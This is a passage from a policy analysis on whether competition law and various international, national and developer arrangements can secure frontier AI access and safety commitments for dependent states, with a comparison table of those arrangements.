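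Competition law might also help some dependent states keep their access to frontier AI. A deal among American developers would affect customers in Europe, India and Brazil, whose competition authorities can act against agreements that harm buyers at home. European law permits some restrictive agreements if consumers get a fair share of the benefits. An authority in Brussels could perhaps argue that continued access, at a reasonable price, is part of that share. Smaller countries could make the same argument, but they would have little power to press it.

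The table compares the offers. It includes the EU's rules because they show what a large group of buyers can demand.

| Offer or arrangement | Access the supplier can't withdraw at will? | Binding on safety? | Can outsiders check? | Vote for dependent states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Only skills from training | No | No | Yes, on its own programme |
| UN panel and Dialogue | No | No | No; the panel only reviews evidence | Yes, in the General Assembly |
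| New Delhi declaration | No | No | No | No; each state chooses whether to endorse |
| American export programme | Partly, if a local company owns the chips | Only security and export rules, mainly on buyers | The US can check buyers, but not the reverse | No |
| Early use of restricted models | No | Only terms of use for customers | Developers monitor customers | No |
| National testing institutes | No | No | Partly, with the developer's consent | No |
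| EU AI rules | No | Yes, for developers selling in the EU | Yes, by the Commission | Only for EU members |
| US–China dialogue | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | No | Only if developers sign and can enforce them | Partly; perplexity is easy to game | No |
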